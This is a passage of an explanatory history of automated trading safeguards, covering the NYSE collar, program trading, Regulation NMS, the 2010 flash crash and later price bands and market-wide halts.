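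Public opinion strongly influenced the choice of index arbitrage as the target. Phelan had received 248 letters from the public against program trading, the buying or selling of baskets of stocks at once, and took them to be about index arbitrage. Yet he told the Senate that waves of basket selling by institutions were a more serious problem, and that the exchange had no ready solution. Portfolio insurers had sold stocks in that way. Gould thought that critics of index arbitrage wanted to "shoot the messenger", since it only carried selling from Chicago to New York. He preferred to enlarge DOT.

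The exchange let this collar lapse on 19 October 1988, when its six-month trial ended. A milder measure, known as the sidecar, applied when S&P 500 futures fell 12 points. The exchange then held program orders in a separate file for five minutes, matched purchases against sales and told the specialists what was left over.

On 13 October 1989 the Dow fell 6.9 percent, mostly in the last 90 minutes, and index arbitrage made up about two-thirds of program selling. After a public outcry, several large brokers temporarily stopped index arbitrage for their own accounts. The SEC approved a new collar in July 1990. It first took effect on 3 August, when the Dow fell 50 points in 23 minutes on news of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, according to WatersTechnology's *IRAQ's Hussein Allows NYSE To Test New Circuit Breaker*.

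The 1990 collar restricted the price of an order instead of its route to the floor. Once the Dow had fallen 50 points, an index arbitrageur could sell a stock only at a price above the last different price. Suppose a stock trades at $40.25 and then at $40.00. Another seller can accept $40.00, but the arbitrageur has to wait until somebody pays more. After a 50-point rise, a matching rule applied to purchases. The restriction ended if the Dow returned to within 25 points of the previous close. Arbitrageurs could still use programs to choose what to trade and how much, but the collar slowed their trades on volatile days.

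Fifty points also became a smaller share of the Dow, falling from 1.9 percent at the end of 1990 to 0.6 percent by late 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Looks to Loosen Dow Trading ‘Collar’*. Although nobody had decided to restrict index arbitrage that heavily, the collar took effect 366 times in 1998, more than once per trading day on average, up from 9 times in 1993.

In February 1999 the exchange changed the collar's trigger from 50 points to 2 percent. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999), the new trigger would have reduced the number of times the collar took effect in 1998 from 366 to 42. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Smith Barney wrote in favor of abolishing the collar altogether. Firms rarely campaign against a rule that doesn't affect them,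 so their letters are some evidence that the collar interfered with trades they wanted to make. The money manager Neuberger Berman opposed the rule change because it expected more index arbitrage and more volatility.

The exchange dropped the sidecar at the same time, saying it was unnecessary because firms sent few program orders while it was in effect. But the sidecar may have been what kept program traders away.

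On 25 October 2007 the exchange filed to repeal the collar, and the SEC waived the usual 30-day wait. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007), the exchange argued that collars neither restrained nor increased volatility, and that prices were as likely to reverse without them. It also found it odd to restrict one strategy when so many others had appeared since 1988. The SEC had made a similar point in 1999 and worried that the collar could disconnect stocks from futures, as the Task Force believed had happened on 20 October 1987.

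### What happened when the collar was on

Overdahl and McMillan (1997), in *Another Day, Another Collar*, ran the most direct test of the collar. They compared 39 occasions between August 1990 and December 1993 when it took effect during the trading day with 27 days between October 1986 and July 1990 when the Dow moved 50 points with no such rule. They used the exchange's records to count index arbitrage minute by minute, for up to 90 minutes before and after the trigger.

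When the collar was on, index arbitrage fell to less than a third of its expected level, and arbitrage that brokers carried out for clients fell to less than 7 percent. This was a very large effect on a computer strategy by the standards of most market safeguards.

It made surprisingly little difference to the rest of the market. Stock and futures prices still moved together, though gaps between them took longer to close. The difference between buying and selling prices for stocks did not change. Overdahl and McMillan suggest that prices can stay linked without arbitrage. A specialist who sees futures drop can lower the price of a stock at once, without waiting for an arbitrageur's order, and an investor who wants to sell can choose the market with the higher price.

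The evidence on volatility is less consistent. Overdahl and McMillan found that short-term volatility fell relative to the comparison days. But the comparison days may have been more volatile already, because the Dow was lower in the late 1980s and 50 points was a larger percentage of it. In *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets*, Goldstein (2015) also found a small reduction, which was larger in rising markets than in falling ones. In *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage*, Ergun (2009) concluded that the collar failed to keep volatility in futures from reaching stocks.

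If index arbitrage mostly carried news between markets, restricting it should have brought a small benefit at best. Harris, Sofianos and Shapiro (1994), in *Program Trading and Intraday Volatility*, found that the stock index moved immediately after arbitrage trades and later reversed only a little of the change. If the trades had been pushing prices far from what the stocks were worth, the reversal should have been larger.

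### Program trading from 1988 to 2008

The exchange published nothing on program trading until August 1988, so there is no comparable figure from before the crash. The closest substitute is a count of orders from the first nine months of 1987, when about 15,000 of the 144,000 orders that reached the exchange's systems each day were program orders. Phelan suspected that firms had failed to mark some program orders.

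The later figures count trades in baskets of at least 15 stocks together worth $1 million or more. The figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Program trading amounted to 17.6 million shares* (1988), the SEC's study of the 1997 halt, and weekly exchange reports such as Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 16.0 Percent Of NYSE Volume During Oct. 4-8* (1999).

| Period | Program trading, percent of NYSE volume | Source |
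|---|---|---|
| August 1988 | 8.1 | Los Angeles Times |
| September 1988 | 12.1 | Los Angeles Times |
| 1996 | 13 | SEC |
| 1997 | 17 | SEC |
| One week, October 1999 | 16.0 | Mondo Visione |
| One week, April 2000 | 19.2 | Mondo Visione |
| One week, August 2001 | 31.4 | Mondo Visione |
| One week, October 2002 | 32.4 | Mondo Visione |
| One week, December 2003 | 43.2 | Mondo Visione |
| One week, July 2005 | 55.8 | Mondo Visione |

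These percentages look larger than they should because the exchange added the shares that programs bought to the shares they sold, but divided by a volume that counts each trade once. As a share of all purchases and sales, the 55.8 percent for July 2005 becomes 27.9 percent. By the exchange's method, the percentage was even higher in weeks when index futures and options expired, such as 68.9 percent in March 2006. Global Custodian's *NYSE Introduces Weekly Program-Trading Data* gives 40.6 percent for such a week in December 2008, apparently as a share of all purchases and sales. If so, it is higher than the March 2006 figure, which would be about 34 percent on the same measure.

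Program trading's share of the exchange's volume rose slowly until 1999 and then more than tripled in less than six years. The exchange loosened the collar in February 1999, but the make-up of program trading suggests that the collar had not been holding it back. Index arbitrage was 30 percent of program trading in 1996, 21 percent in 1997 and about 10 percent in the week from December 2003. Multiplying each figure by program trading's share in the table gives roughly 4 percent of the exchange's volume. So index arbitrage, the strategy that the collar restricted, kept a steady share of the market, and nearly all the growth came from programs that the collar never covered.

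Some of these newer strategies were the quantitative programs that kept selling on 27 October 1997. They bought and sold small baskets of stocks that a model rated as cheap or expensive. Index arbitrage was shrinking as a share of program trading. The SEC's staff thought the collar might be part of the reason, but that the decline could equally reflect the growth of the newer strategies. If the collar did push firms from index arbitrage into those strategies, it changed the kind of computer trading they did without reducing the amount.

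The program-trading share is a rough measure of how much trading computers decided. It included trades in 200 stocks that a fund manager had personally picked and sent to the exchange as one basket, but excluded those of a program that traded a single stock all day with nobody watching.

### Dealers who did not answer

The crash led directly to more automation on Nasdaq, the market for stocks not listed on an exchange. Nasdaq had no trading floor. Competing dealers posted prices on a screen and took most orders by telephone, but the computerized Small Order Execution System (SOES) could fill orders of up to 1,000 shares at a dealer's posted price. Dealers could choose whether to take part.

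Many dealers stopped taking part in Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System (SOES) when investors most needed them. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, four of the 50 largest firms stayed out on Monday, 19 October 1987, and 18 stayed out on Tuesday. The system also shut off automatically in any stock where one dealer's bid matched another's asking price. In the 50 leading Nasdaq stocks, automatic trading was unavailable for an average of 43 percent of Monday and 53 percent of Tuesday.

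Orders that the computers would have filled went to the telephones instead. Some dealers did not answer, and others could not keep up with the calls. The Task Force could not tell how many had deliberately stopped answering.

In June 1988 the dealers' association that ran Nasdaq made the Small Order Execution System (SOES) compulsory for dealers in its main stocks and penalized those who withdrew. A dealer who posted a price now had to trade at it, up to a set number of shares, without seeing the order first. The computer's role was very narrow, since people still set the prices, but dealers could no longer refuse these orders because regulators trusted them less than the computer.

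Fast traders soon found a way to profit from this. Suppose good news arrives and most dealers raise the price they will pay for a stock to $20.50, but one slow dealer is still offering to sell at $20.25. A trader can buy 1,000 shares from the slow dealer through SOES, sell them to another dealer and make $250 in seconds. Dealers called these traders "SOES bandits". The trade gave the bandits a reason to use software that scanned prices and sent orders quickly, and it gave dealers a reason to update their prices by computer.

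### From larger systems to Regulation NMS

The New York exchange responded to the crash by buying more capacity. Before October 1987, it had planned to be able to handle 600 million shares a day by 1990. Phelan told the Senate that it would now reach that level by June 1988 and a billion by the end of 1989. The exchange also added printers on the floor, where orders had piled up, and planned to double the number of electronic order books within the year. Average trading had dropped to about 145 million shares a day by the late summer of 1988, so the crash explains the hurry much better than ordinary growth does.

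From 1988, the exchange put small orders from individuals ahead of others in its system whenever the Dow had moved 25 points, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. In 1989 and 1991, the SEC also asked exchanges to estimate and test their capacity and to have outsiders review their systems.

On 28 October 1997 the New York exchange and Nasdaq each handled more than a billion shares, and the SEC's staff found nothing like the breakdowns of 1987. The SEC then cited this capacity, by then five times the volumes of October 1987, as one of its reasons for doubting that the collar was still appropriate. This reasoning is close to the permission hypothesis. But larger systems don't limit what a trading program can do, and they also made it easier to send more orders.

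The 1987 crash contributed less to the rise of electronic communications networks. Instinet, the oldest, dates from 1969. Island, one of the fastest, did grow out of SOES trading. Its founders, who launched it in 1996, came from Datek, a brokerage known for that business. But the networks became serious competitors mainly because the SEC's 1997 order-handling rules put their prices on the same screens as the dealers'. Those rules followed evidence that Nasdaq dealers had been keeping the gap between their buying and selling prices artificially wide, a scandal unrelated to the crash.

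Members of the New York exchange then voted to repeal Rule 390, which had tied trading in stocks listed before 1979 to the exchange floor. WatersTechnology's *Rule 390 Is History* attributes the vote to competition from electronic networks.

Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, did more to automate trading in the exchange's own stocks. Its main rule, in force from 2007, forbids a market to trade at a worse price than another market is displaying, but only if the better price is available immediately and automatically. Suppose a specialist in New York offered a stock at $20.00 and an electronic market offered it at $20.01. Under the previous rules, the electronic market was supposed to give the specialist time to respond before it sold at the higher price. Under the new rule, it could sell at $20.01 without waiting if the specialist had to fill orders by hand. The rule therefore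 protected an exchange's prices only if computers could trade against them, and New York automated most of its floor trading in 2006 and 2007.

The rule also made it harder to trade without programs. A broker with a large order had to compare prices across several markets and split the order among them before those prices changed, which a person could not do fast enough. High-frequency traders could exploit small differences between markets.

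The crash explains very little of this. In 1975, twelve years before the crash, Congress had told the SEC to develop a national market system, and Regulation NMS was meant to make markets compete on price. Toronto had introduced automatic matching in 1977 and Paris in 1986. US markets would very probably have automated without the crash, though Nasdaq's dealers might have relied on their telephones for a few more years.

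## What did automated traders do in the flash crash of 6 May 2010?

On 6 May 2010, US stock indexes fell 5 to 6 percent in about four and a half minutes, starting just after 2:40 p.m., and recovered most of that loss within the next 15 minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. No news explained either move. During those minutes, an execution algorithm was selling index futures for a mutual fund company, high-frequency traders were buying and reselling the futures, and many stock dealers' automatic systems shut themselves off.

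The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which staff of the SEC and the CFTC released on 30 September 2010. The agencies' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published twelve days after the crash, had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism. Bad news about European government debt had unsettled markets all day on 6 May, and by mid-afternoon few traders were still offering to buy in large quantities.

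### Selling 9 percent of the volume

At 2:32 the mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Regulators did not name the company, but PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010) cited an Associated Press source who identified it as Waddell & Reed. According to CME Group (2010), the sale hedged part of a $75 billion portfolio.

The company used an execution algorithm that tried each minute to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. A volume target is supposed to keep a large order inconspicuous by selling more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. This works as long as high volume means that many people want to buy. But volume can also be high because the same contracts change hands several times in a minute without reaching anyone who wants to keep them.

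Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the algorithm does. The algorithm starts by selling 9 percent of that, or 1,800 contracts. If the buyers keep them, total volume rises to 21,800, and the algorithm sells 1,962 contracts in the next minute. If fast traders instead resell each of the 1,800 contracts eight times, total volume rises to 36,200, and the algorithm sells 3,258.

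| Minute | Contracts sold, no resales | Five resales of each contract | Eight resales of each contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 2,772 | 3,258 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 3,297 | 4,439 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 3,580 | 5,396 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 3,733 | 6,170 |

If B is the other traders' own volume and k is the number of resales, the pace eventually settles at 0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + k)). With eight resales, that is about 9,500 contracts a minute, nearly five times the pace with none. With eleven or more, the pace keeps growing until the order is finished, even though the number of investors who want to own the contracts is the same in every column.

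High-frequency traders resold contracts to one another on 6 May, though nobody knows how many resales there were. According to the joint report, they exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27, about half of all trading, and ended with only about 200 more contracts than they had started with. The report compared this to passing a hot potato. The algorithm sold faster as volume rose, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

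### An earlier sale that took five hours

Only two other single-day sales of E-minis in the previous twelve months had been as large as this one, and the same company had made one of them. According to the joint report, its staff entered some orders by hand over the day that time, and used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

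This comparison is the clearest evidence from the flash crash about delegated authority, because the seller, the contract and the size of the sale were roughly the same. The algorithm used on 6 May had a narrow scope, but it had almost complete control over the speed of selling and no price limit. Selling 75,000 contracts evenly over five hours would mean selling 250 a minute, whereas the average on 6 May was close to 4,000 a minute. A limit 2 percent below the starting price would have stopped the selling well before the price reached its low.

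The comparison doesn't show how much of the fall a slower sale would have prevented. The market was under unusual strain on 6 May, when trading volume was more than twice that of the preceding days, and even a careful sale might have pushed prices down. A person also chose the algorithm's settings. In *The Telltale Trade*, a trade-press column, Daly questioned the wisdom of using a "fire-and-forget algorithm" for such a large order, but thought anyone could have made the mistake.

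### Who bought the contracts

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the futures market that day. It uses confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which account was on each side. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days.

They classed an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold all day but held little at any time. Its net position at the end of the day had to average no more than 5 percent of its trading volume over the three days before the crash, and it had to stay close to that position during the day. They called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

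| Group | How the study defined it | What it did while prices fell on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active intermediaries | Never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and sold about 2,000 just before the low |
| Market makers | All other intermediaries | Never held more than 1,500, and kept what they had bought until after the low |
| Fundamental sellers and buyers | Ended the day with a net position of at least 15 percent of their volume | Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than buyers bought |
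| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else who traded at least 10 contracts | Bought most of the difference |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts | Made up less than 1 percent of volume |

The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in these minutes, almost exactly the amount by which fundamental traders' sales exceeded their purchases. The intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. They could hold a contract for a few seconds until another buyer turned up, but they couldn't take over a position of this size. Many of the opportunistic traders could take it over, probably because they were selling stocks at the same time. This was index arbitrage, and it spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market, as it had in 1987.

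Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders changed their behavior as prices fell. For every second, they compared the change in the group's holdings with price changes in that second and the twenty before it. The relationship was about the same during the fall as on the three previous days, whereas for market makers it changed. High-frequency traders' share of trading dropped from 34 percent on the previous days to 29 percent on 6 May, but total trading was much higher that day.

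When prices were about to rise, high-frequency traders normally tended to buy the last contracts at the old price and then let others buy at the new one, which is not what people expect of a dealer. On the days before the crash, they did 34 percent of the buying from sellers' posted offers overall, but 58 percent just before the price rose and 15 percent just afterwards. They did the same in reverse when prices fell, and the pattern was similar on 6 May.

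In the 2011 version of the study, the team concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made the market more volatile by how they responded to the selling. The final version puts more weight on how little their trading changed. These findings are compatible because a program that sells its holdings after a few seconds does little harm when other buyers are waiting, but adds to a fall in prices when there are none.

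The high-frequency programs had a much wider scope than the sell algorithm, but they kept to very small positions. These position limits protected the firms well, and the firms stayed within them by selling to others.

### Five seconds in Chicago

By 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders for E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the quantity at the start of the day. Stop logic, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, then halted trading for five seconds.

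Stop logic guards against cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. A cascade occurs when one such order pushes the price down far enough to trigger the next. Before carrying out a trade that would start a cascade, the exchange's computer checks how far the price would move. If the move would exceed a set range, six index points for the E-mini, the computer stops all trading in the contract. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no order is filled. Trading then resumes with an auction like the one at the start of each day. Stop logic had already paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008.

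The market reopened 0.75 points higher after a five-second pause and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to a speech that CME Group published. Few people could have judged the market and typed an order during the pause, so programs probably supplied most of the new bids.

The sell algorithm sold faster after the pause. It had sold about 2,600 contracts a minute while prices were falling, and it then sold the remaining 40,000 at roughly 7,000 a minute, finishing by about 2:51. Prices rose anyway, so the lack of buyers before the pause mattered at least as much as the pace of the selling.

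The official reports and CME Group credit the pause with bringing buyers back. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) suggests another possible reason for the recovery. Some reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a stock, began to reach the public price feed late at about the time the crash began, and the delay kept growing. Once it reached 90 seconds, the rules then in force required a label marking those trades as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have stopped buying because they could not tell which prices were current, and returned when the labels identified the delayed trades. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, since the delays could also have been merely a symptom of heavy trading. James Angel, whose paper on electronic markets had appeared that February, also told the Senate Homeland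 Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that bad data had made the crash worse. The pause and the labels came moments apart, so the timing can't separate their effects.

### Accenture at one cent

While futures recovered, hundreds of individual stocks and funds kept falling. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. One trade in the auction house Sotheby's was at $100,000 a share.

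This happened because many of the firms that normally buy in a falling market had left. Their systems were set to stop automatically when prices moved beyond certain thresholds, so that staff could check what was happening. According to the joint report, the staff worried that the prices might be data errors, that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades and leave them with one side of a position, or that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few stocks, because volume in many stocks had jumped almost tenfold.

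For a few minutes, people did take control from trading programs. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many firms took it at once, it removed the buyers from the market. The exchange's pause avoided this problem because it stopped selling as well as buying.

The absurd prices came from stub quotes. Market makers always had to post both a buying and a selling price, and a firm that did not want to trade could meet this duty with a bid of one cent or an offer of $100,000. Normally, nobody traded at those prices because there were better orders. On 6 May there were sometimes no better orders left, so investors' market orders went to the stub quotes. Stop-loss orders made this worse, because many of them turn into market orders when the price reaches a chosen level.

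Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Many of the trades were for small investors. About 70 percent of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks or other assets and trade like a single stock. Exchanges cancelled only the trades that met the 60 percent cutoff, so an investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who sold it for $17 did not.

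The preliminary report found that about 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price. Regulatory staff also investigated whether differences between exchanges had made the crash worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a stock after a sharp move, but orders could go to other exchanges still trading at full speed. Some market participants thought the slowdown had left the market with fewer buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to arrive.

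### Could one seller have caused it?

CME Group, which had a commercial interest in defending its market, objected to the focus on a single customer. It pointed out that the customer's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day. The customer accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the worst three and a half minutes, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. Other traders also didn't know how much it had left to sell. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, likewise wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

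The 5 percent figure doesn't show that the algorithm had little effect. The algorithm based each minute's sales on the volume of the minute before, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, it would sell only 4.5 percent of the current volume. Most of the other sales came from traders who were also buying. A firm that buys 1,000 contracts and sells them a second later adds 1,000 to the day's sales but leaves no more contracts for others to hold. The algorithm's sales of 35,000 contracts were very large compared with the gap between long-term selling and buying.

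Still, the size of the sale alone can't explain the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula for price impact, which they also applied to the 1987 crash, predicts that this sale would lower prices by less than 1 percent. They suggest that the unusual speed of the selling made the fall larger.

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that the market had become fragile before the large sale began. They measured what they call order-flow toxicity, the risk that a dealer is trading with people who know more than it does. They divided trading into blocks of equal volume and, for each block, divided the difference between buyer-initiated and seller-initiated volume by the total. A block of 10,000 contracts scores 0.1 if sellers initiated 5,500 and buyers 4,500, and 0.6 if sellers initiated 8,000 and buyers 2,000. The measure is the average score over recent blocks. When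 it is high, dealers keep buying from people who turn out to be right to sell, so they lose money and may stop buying.

The measure was abnormally high in the hours before the crash, which fits the evidence that buyers had been withdrawing since the morning. But Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied in 2014 that it peaked after the crash and mostly reflected trading volume. It is better evidence that the market was under strain than that anybody could have predicted the crash.

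Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen blame the crash on a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Arbitrage normally connects a large seller of E-minis to buyers of SPY and the underlying stocks. Without it, the seller can reach only buyers of E-minis. In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, Menkveld (2017) describes how, seconds before the crash, prices moved unusually far apart between the E-mini and SPY, and between different markets for the 31 index stocks that fell most. INSEAD, Yueshen's business school, reported in INSEAD Knowledge that the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

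That order of events is useful evidence, though a shortage of buyers could have caused both the divergence and the crash. In the published version, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Their account adds to the official one more than it contradicts it, because it explains why the sale overwhelmed one market when the combined markets could have absorbed it. Nanex, a market data company, had argued that Waddell & Reed's algorithm only waited for buyers to come to it, but Menkveld and Yueshen found from the firm's trading records that half of the algorithm's orders were market orders and half were limit orders.

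### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis on his own account in London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. They alleged that a program kept large sell orders a few price levels above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that nobody could fill them. Other traders would see many contracts for sale and lower their prices.

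The CFTC said that Sarao had contributed to the crash. CME Group (2015) responded that it and regulators had already concluded that the futures market was not the cause, though it offered to review any new information. However, the joint report had traced the trigger to a sale of futures.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation against Sarao by reconstructing every change in the E-mini's visible orders, to the millisecond. Sell orders heavily outnumbered buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the current one, which is consistent with what Sarao allegedly did. They then checked on a number of days whether such imbalances far from the current price predicted later price moves. They found little or no relationship, and any effect was tiny. The government's experts had concluded that the effect was significant.

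According to the prosecutors' timeline, Sarao switched off the program at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. That makes it harder to blame the program for what followed, though its orders might already have scared off some buyers. Aldrich and colleagues say they can't rule this out, because nobody outside the trading firms knows which signals the firms' algorithms used. They think the official explanation, a large sale in a nervous market, is enough to account for the crash without Sarao. In their simulation, the risk of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders taking orders out of the market to slower investors with a view on what stocks are worth.

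Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea established that he had broken the law, but not that he had caused the crash. If his orders contributed to it, they did so because other firms' programs reacted to orders without distinguishing genuine ones from fake ones.

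### What firms and investors did next

There is little evidence that anyone cut back their use of algorithms after the flash crash. The best-documented withdrawals from the market happened automatically that afternoon, and by 3:08 most securities were trading at normal prices again. The trading records that Kirilenko and colleagues used end that day, so they can't show whether a firm later reduced its limits or dropped a strategy.

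In slides for an early version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues cite a June 2010 survey in which more than 80 percent of US retail financial advisors named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the volatility on 6 May. The survey measured only what advisors believed, and those who blamed computers could still send their clients' orders to the same brokers.

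The seller had the best reason to change its methods. Menkveld and Yueshen found that such a crash is extremely costly for a large seller that depends on the buyers in one market. But CME Group defended the seller's order entry as legitimate and consistent with market practice, which suggests that such instructions were fairly ordinary.

Officials and exchanges did not concentrate on what people may delegate to an execution algorithm either. Chilton called for circuit breakers, price limits and other "time-outs". CME Group wanted stock exchanges to adopt pauses like its own, abolish stub quotes and agree in advance on which trades they would cancel. In June the SEC approved a trial of trading halts for individual stocks, which price bands later replaced. In November it adopted the market access rule, which it had proposed before the crash. None of these measures required a person to approve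 a $4 billion order with no price limit.

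## Do price bands and market-wide halts limit algorithms or only pause them?

Exchanges began halting individual stocks in June 2010, a few weeks after the flash crash. If a stock moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. These single-stock circuit breakers took effect only after the trades that triggered them. One mistaken trade could therefore halt trading in a healthy stock, and an investor who had sold at an absurd price still needed the exchange to cancel the sale.

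Their replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents such trades by giving each stock a price band, a moving upper and lower limit outside which nobody may trade. According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), the exchanges filed the plan in April 2011 and began a trial in April 2013. The SEC extended the trial six times before making the plan permanent in 2019.

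The SEC also approved new limits for the whole market in 2012. The old 10 percent limit had not stopped trading during the flash crash. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), by the stock exchange IEX, describes a consensus that a halt would have been better. Under the new rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. Each halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A 20 percent fall closes the market until the next day.

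### How the band works for a $50 stock

If a large company's shares have traded at an average of $50.00 over the last five minutes, the LULD Plan uses that average as the reference price. For most of the day, the plan sets the band for such a stock at 5 percent on either side, so trades can take place only between $47.50 and $52.50. The reference price changes at most once every 30 seconds, and only if the new average is at least 1 percent away.

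If a program sells so heavily that the lowest asking price drops to $47.50 and no buyer will pay that much, the stock enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50, or the sellers cancel their orders, trading continues. If any of those orders remain after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause.

During the pause, the exchange collects orders, then holds an auction that sets a single price. It can extend the pause if necessary, and other exchanges have to wait for the auction. If the stock reopens at $46.00, the new band runs from $43.70 to $48.30.

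The band is 10 percent for smaller companies' shares and wider for stocks priced at $3 or less. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the band for large companies doubles, which in this example allows trades between $45 and $55.

Under these rules, a stock trading at $39.98, as Accenture was on 6 May 2010, could not drop to one cent, because sales would stop at about $38. But the band limits only how fast a price moves. A stock that fell by half a percent a minute would go from $50 to about $37 in an hour without a pause, because the reference price would follow it down and keep it inside its band.

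The SEC reported that more than 90 percent of limit states ended in under five seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to notice one and type an order. The 15-second window therefore relies mostly on other programs to supply the missing buyers.

### More than a thousand pauses in one day

The bands had a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy set off heavy selling around the world. SEC figures in The Trade show that more than 20 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 fell at least 10 percent below Friday's close in the first 15 minutes of New York trading. The bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds, an average of more than three pauses each, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

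The price of an exchange-traded fund normally stays close to the value of its holdings because market makers buy the fund when it is cheaper than its stocks and sell it when it is more expensive. Nearly half of the stocks the funds held opened late at the New York Stock Exchange that morning. Market makers could not be sure what the funds were worth and had more difficulty hedging anything they bought.

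Gerig and Murphy (2016), two SEC economists, compared 926 funds in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. The quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds that had lost the most standing orders were five times as likely to pause as those that had lost the fewest. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund followed the S&P 500, with the closest followers 21 times as likely to pause as the funds that followed it least. Investors sell such funds when they want to leave the whole market quickly, and automated traders are also more active in them. The data did not show which traders had withdrawn.

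The pauses probably made the morning worse. The ICI, which represents investment funds, thought the exchanges' different procedures for reopening a stock might have added to the volatility. The bands also obstructed recoveries, because a fund that reopened far too low could hit its upper limit on the way back up and be paused again. The bands for large stocks and funds narrowed from 10 percent to 5 percent at 9:45, in the middle of the rebound.

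The exchanges then amended the rules on prices and reopenings, but not what a trading program may do. In 2016 they corrected how they set reference prices for stocks that had opened without a trade, which had been causing needless pauses. From November 2017 no exchange could resume trading after a pause until the listing exchange had held its auction, and an auction that did not produce a price could run longer with a wider price range. In February 2020 they stopped doubling the bands in the first 15 minutes of trading.

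Studies differ on how well the bands worked in their early years. One by SEC economists found, using some methods, that the bands reduced extreme temporary price swings more than the single-stock breakers had. Another paper by SEC staff found many pauses in smaller companies' shares and no reduction in clearly erroneous trades. The SEC replied that the faulty reference prices might explain the unfavorable results. That is plausible, since pauses became much rarer after the exchanges corrected those prices.

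### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide limits stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The figures below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote at the SEC's request.

| Date | When the S&P 500 reached −7 percent | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −7.6 percent |
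| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −5.2 percent |

Computers halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds on time, but CME staff in Chicago had to stop futures trading by hand. They learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute later, after some 4,400 contracts had traded. Futures had also hit their own 5 percent overnight limit before each of the first three halts. CME later widened that limit to 7 percent and now reopens index futures five minutes before stocks, so that stock traders have a price to go by.

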